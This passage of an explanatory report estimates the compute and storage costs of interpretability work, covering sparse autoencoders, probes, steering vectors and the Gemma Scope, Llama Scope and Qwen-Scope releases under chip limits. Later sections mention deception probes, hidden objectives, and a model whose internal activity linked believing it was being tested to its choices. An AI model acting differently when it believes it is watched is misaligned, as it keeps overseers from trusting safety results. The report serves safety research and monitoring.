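loss  =  ‖ h − ĥ ‖²
```

Here h is the activation and ĥ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts the matrices E and D and the vectors b and c. ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros, and TopK keeps only the k largest values. The list z has one entry per feature. It might have 32,768 entries, with only 50 above zero for any one token. Each column of D is one feature's direction in the model's activity.

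The features have no names at this point. To label one, a researcher collects the passages where it is most active and asks a language model what they have in common. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) checked such labels in *Gemma Scope 2* by giving a model the label and a mixture of passages, then asking which passages activate the feature.

The last step is to intervene, which tests whether a feature affects behaviour or only accompanies it. The researcher replaces h with h + αd, where d is the feature's direction and α sets the strength. A negative α suppresses the feature. *Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Qwen model that answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. One of the most active features was for Chinese text, and suppressing it kept the answer in English.

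Collecting activations and intervening both require access to the model's internals, so outsiders can do this work on Qwen or Llama but not on Claude or GPT.

### Storage and chip time

Activations take up much more space than text. At two bytes per number, one activation of width 4,096 takes 8,192 bytes, so one layer's activations for a billion tokens take about 8 terabytes. The text takes about 2 gigabytes. Saving the output of all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B for the same tokens would take about 260 terabytes.

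A team can avoid most of this by generating activations as it needs them. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), from Fudan University and two other Shanghai institutions, kept a temporary store of activations on the chips. Whenever training had used half of the store, the language model refilled it and the software shuffled the contents. With this method, one Nvidia A100 is enough to train an SAE on an 8-billion-parameter model. However, the model may have to process the same text again for each new SAE.

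Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) made the opposite choice at Google DeepMind in *Gemma Scope*. They calculated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days usually costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once. Regenerating might be cheaper for a team that rents its disks. The activations from one layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B for 8 billion tokens take up about 100 tebibytes (110 terabytes) at the four bytes per number that Google used. Storing them for a month would cost $2,200 at an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, while regenerating them would take about 100 H100-hours, or $200 at $2 an hour. A team short of storage could therefore regenerate activations with a modest amount of compute.

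The table below lists estimated chip times for work on an 8-billion-parameter model, assuming H100s run at 40% of peak speed, as in the earlier examples.

| Work | Tokens | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Collect activations for a linear probe | 10 million | 0.1 |
| One SAE with 32,768 features, on one layer | 1 billion | 12 |
| The same SAE on each of 32 layers | 1 billion | 47 |
| SAEs with 131,072 features on each of 32 layers | 8 billion | 1,250 |

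Even the last row would cost only about $2,500. Real projects cost more, because researchers train several versions and discard failures. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that training a single SAE on a language model takes about 24 hours on one A100.

Labelling the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can cost as much as training it. Suppose a language model reads twenty 100-token passages for each feature and writes a 100-token description. At the DeepSeek V4 Pro prices in the red-teaming example, labelling all 131,072 features of one SAE would cost about $500.

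Collecting activations and training the SAE both depend mainly on arithmetic speed, so an H20 would take nearly seven times as long as an H100. The H800's slow links matter much less. Lieberum and colleagues found that chips sharing a large SAE need to exchange very little data if each holds part of it.

### Google's two releases

Gemma Scope, released in 2024, remains the best-documented large project. It contains more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features in total, covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models and selected layers of a third. Google released over 2,000 SAEs if versions that allow more or fewer active features are counted separately. The team trained each SAE on 4 to 16 billion tokens and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations in total.

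Lieberum and colleagues say Gemma Scope used over 20% of GPT-3's training compute. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, so Gemma Scope took at least 6 × 10²², or roughly 44,000 H100-hours worth $88,000. Google DeepMind (2024) says the project used about 15% of Gemma 2 9B's training compute, which gives a similar figure.

DeepSeek reported more than three times as many chip-hours for R1 and R1-Zero, so a leading Chinese developer could supply the computing for a project of this size. Labelling all 30 million features under the assumptions above would add about $115,000. Storage could cost more than either the computing or the labelling. At $20 per terabyte, renting 20 pebibytes would cost about $450,000 a month, so a company without its own storage has good reason to generate activations as it needs them instead of saving them.

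Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer of five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. For each size, Google trained SAEs for both the base model and the chat-tuned version. It also released tools that follow features across layers, which are harder to train. In a simple implementation, their parameters and operations both grow with the square of the number of layers, so covering 40 layers instead of 4 takes a hundred times as many of each. McDougall and colleagues used special kernels that skip inactive features, which made the operations grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers. They also started training from finished single-layer SAEs.

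Google trained the most demanding type, the cross-layer transcoder, only for the 270-million and 1-billion-parameter models. A transcoder imitates the calculation inside part of a layer, and the cross-layer version does this for many layers together. Researchers use it to trace how one feature leads to another, so a chip shortage may limit this work first.

### Probes and steering vectors

Much useful interpretability needs no SAE. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight and adds the results:

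```
score  =  w·h + b
```

A researcher who wants to detect deception collects examples of honest and deceptive answers, records the model's activations, and chooses the probe's parameters, w and b, so that its scores separate the two groups. For a model of width 4,096, the probe has 4,097 parameters. With 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, collecting the activations takes about seven minutes on an H100. Saving one activation per example takes about 80 megabytes.

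A steering vector changes a model's behaviour rather than detecting it. In a simple version, the researcher averages the activations for two sets of examples, subtracts one average from the other and adds the difference to the model's activations as it generates text. This works like steering with an SAE feature, but it doesn't require training an SAE to find the direction. The extra computation is tiny, so steering works on any chip that can run the model, including the H20.

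Methods that need little compute require the researcher to know what to look for and have examples of it, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reveal a feature that nobody thought to search for. But the low-compute methods are often good enough, and sometimes better. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet recognises when it is being tested, in which simple steering was more effective than complex methods.

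### Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope

Llama Scope consists of 256 sparse autoencoders (SAEs), trained at several places in every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The Fudan team trained versions with about 32,000 and 128,000 features. GPT-4o described and scored a sample of 768 features, and people who checked some of them found no clear meaning in about 10%.

The team presents its method as suitable for academic research, unlike the storage-heavy approach of industrial laboratories. A university in another country would have the same reason to adapt to limited resources in this way. The project also depended on American companies for the model it studied and the one that labelled the features. A team starting now could use a Chinese open-weight model for both.

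Alibaba's Qwen-Scope, released in May 2026, is a much larger project. It has 544 SAEs, two for every layer of seven Qwen models with 1.7 to 35 billion parameters. If Alibaba trained each SAE on 8 billion tokens, as Google did for most of Gemma Scope, the whole set would have taken about 9,000 H100-hours, worth $18,000. The earlier estimate for pre-training a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model was 5.5 million hours.

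| Release | Models covered | Largest model (parameters) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma 2 | 27 billion | All layers of two models, some of the others |
| Llama Scope (2024) | Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | All layers |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Gemma 3 | 27 billion | All layers, plus tools that span layers |
| Qwen-Scope (2026) | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | 35 billion | All layers |

Google's release is more thorough because its SAEs cover three places in each layer, while Qwen-Scope's cover one. But a Chinese company under chip limits still published SAEs for models of about the same size some months later. This suggests that the limits left it enough compute for this kind of research.

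Alibaba trained its SAEs on base models in all but one case. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds other researchers' SAEs for three Qwen3 models tuned to follow instructions. These cover every layer of the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter models but only some layers of the 8-billion-parameter one.

### Interpretability as a way to save training

Alibaba used its sparse autoencoders partly to improve training, including safety training. Deng and colleagues looked for safety-related features that their existing examples rarely activated, then generated new examples to activate them. A model given supervised fine-tuning on 4,000 ordinary safety examples and 4,000 of these targeted ones scored 77.75% on safety, compared with 72.00% when 4,000 other synthetic safety examples replaced the targeted ones. The gain came from choosing better data, without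 online reinforcement learning.

They also used SAEs to stop models from switching languages unexpectedly. During SFT, they penalised the model whenever a feature for the unwanted language became too active. In one experiment, a 1.7-billion-parameter model switched to Chinese in 0.81% of answers after ordinary SFT, 0.66% after SFT and GRPO, and 0.22% after SFT with the penalty. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the rate was only slightly lower with the penalty (0.66%) than with GRPO (0.70%). An offline method guided by interpretability can sometimes replace online RL, although the developer must train the SAE first.

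SAEs can make online RL more efficient too. Suppose a fault appears in one rollout in a thousand. With eight rollouts per question, fewer than 1% of groups would contain an example, and the model would seldom learn to avoid it. Alibaba had this problem with models that repeat themselves endlessly. Deng and colleagues used a repetition feature to force the fault in one rollout of every group, so the model always had a bad example to learn from. Repetition fell much faster than with ordinary online RL in all three models they tested.

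The same approach might help with rare harmful behaviour, but the team tested it only on repetition. Steering the model towards good rollouts failed because it could not make the model solve problems that require exact reasoning. These experiments show a practical use for interpretability beyond safety, which gives a developer short of chips a reason not to cut it.

### The largest models

The models in these releases are far smaller than the best Chinese ones. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token, and 61 layers with activations of width 7,168. Training a separate SAE with 131,072 features for each layer, using 8 billion tokens, would take about 4,300 H800-hours, or 0.16% of the H800-hours used to pre-train V3.

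A model this large may need many more features, though. He and colleagues list earlier American projects that used up to 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet and 16 million for GPT-4. Training an SAE with 34 million features on a single layer of V3 would take about 16,000 H800-hours. Covering all 61 layers would take about a million H800-hours, or 38% of the compute used to pre-train V3, although better kernels could reduce this considerably. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have better access to chips, also limited themselves to one layer each at that scale.

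An 8-billion-parameter model fits on one A100, but DeepSeek-V3 needs at least nine chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, even at one byte per parameter. A Chinese university that cannot buy or rent that many chips can study small Qwen models but not the largest DeepSeek ones. Many universities in other countries cannot afford them either, so export limits add to a shortage that academics already had.

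### Running the tools on Ascend

Researchers commonly use TransformerLens and nnsight to read and change activations, and SAELens to train SAEs. All three are built around PyTorch, which Huawei has adapted for its Ascend chips, but it is unclear how well they run there. SAE training consists mostly of ordinary matrix multiplication, and the Shenzhen team that fine-tuned DeepSeek-V4 found that this ran well on Ascend. Developers would need to rewrite the special kernels that the cross-layer tools use, perhaps with help from AI. Clark describes AscendGYM in *Import AI 482*. It is a benchmark from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute for programs that write faster Ascend kernels.

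Silent errors like the one Yu found are a greater concern, because a researcher might label features that came from a software fault.

### Use in release decisions

Interpretability affects safety most directly when its results can delay or change a release. Anthropic has partly done this. For Claude Mythos 5.2, one of its most capable models, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed the transcripts of automated safety tests, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. In 43% of transcripts, the model's internal activity linked the belief that it was being tested to a choice it made, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5.

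cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports these figures from the system card, the safety document that Anthropic published with the model. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without one, it is hard to know how far to trust the safety results. The scores were part of Anthropic's assessment, but they do not show that a worse result would have stopped the release.

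Alibaba's use of interpretability is less developed in this respect. *Qwen-Scope* lists monitoring for deception, hidden objectives and susceptibility to jailbreaks as future work. DeepSeek's safety report on R1 relied on tests of the model's answers. Chip time is unlikely to explain the difference, because Alibaba had already trained the SAEs and running one on test transcripts takes very little compute. Chinese registration tests do not require this kind of evidence, which may matter more.

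### Specialists and doubtful payoff

Few people anywhere specialise in interpretability. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Reverse engineering* estimates that 100 to 200 full-time researchers try to work out models' internal mechanisms. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) puts the number in more practical interpretability at 30 to 60. Neither gives figures by country. Assuming a salary of $300,000, one researcher costs as much per year as 150,000 H100-hours, over three times the compute used for Gemma Scope. A company that wants to do more interpretability may find it harder to hire researchers than to get chips.

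A lab may also doubt that the work is worth doing. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains that Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says that the team had given fundamental research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) a lower priority, even as it released a new set of them. Researchers still have no agreed way to measure how good an SAE is.

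Anthropic made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that its interpretability team had long aimed to understand models' mechanisms fully but found complete explanations difficult. The team now favours work likely to help safety within about 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour that a model does not mention in its written reasoning. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text already support some of Anthropic's monitors but are not reliable enough to be the main defence.

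Both companies have far more compute than any university, so a lack of chips does not explain why they gave up on complete explanations. A Chinese developer that never attempted them may have reached the same judgement. But Lindsey also argues that interpretability is becoming more urgent, because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The difficulty of complete explanations does not excuse a developer that still skips methods that need less compute.

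Open weights give Chinese developers another reason to do less interpretability research themselves. Once a company publishes its weights, anyone with enough chips can examine the model, as the Fudan team did with Meta's. The company gets this research free, but only after it has decided to release the model.

Preparing interpretability tools earlier need not take much extra compute. Zhengfu He and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the base model of Llama-3.1-8B and found that nearly all those they tested worked about as well on the instruction-tuned version. A developer could therefore train SAEs on its base model during alignment training and have them ready to examine the finished model before release.
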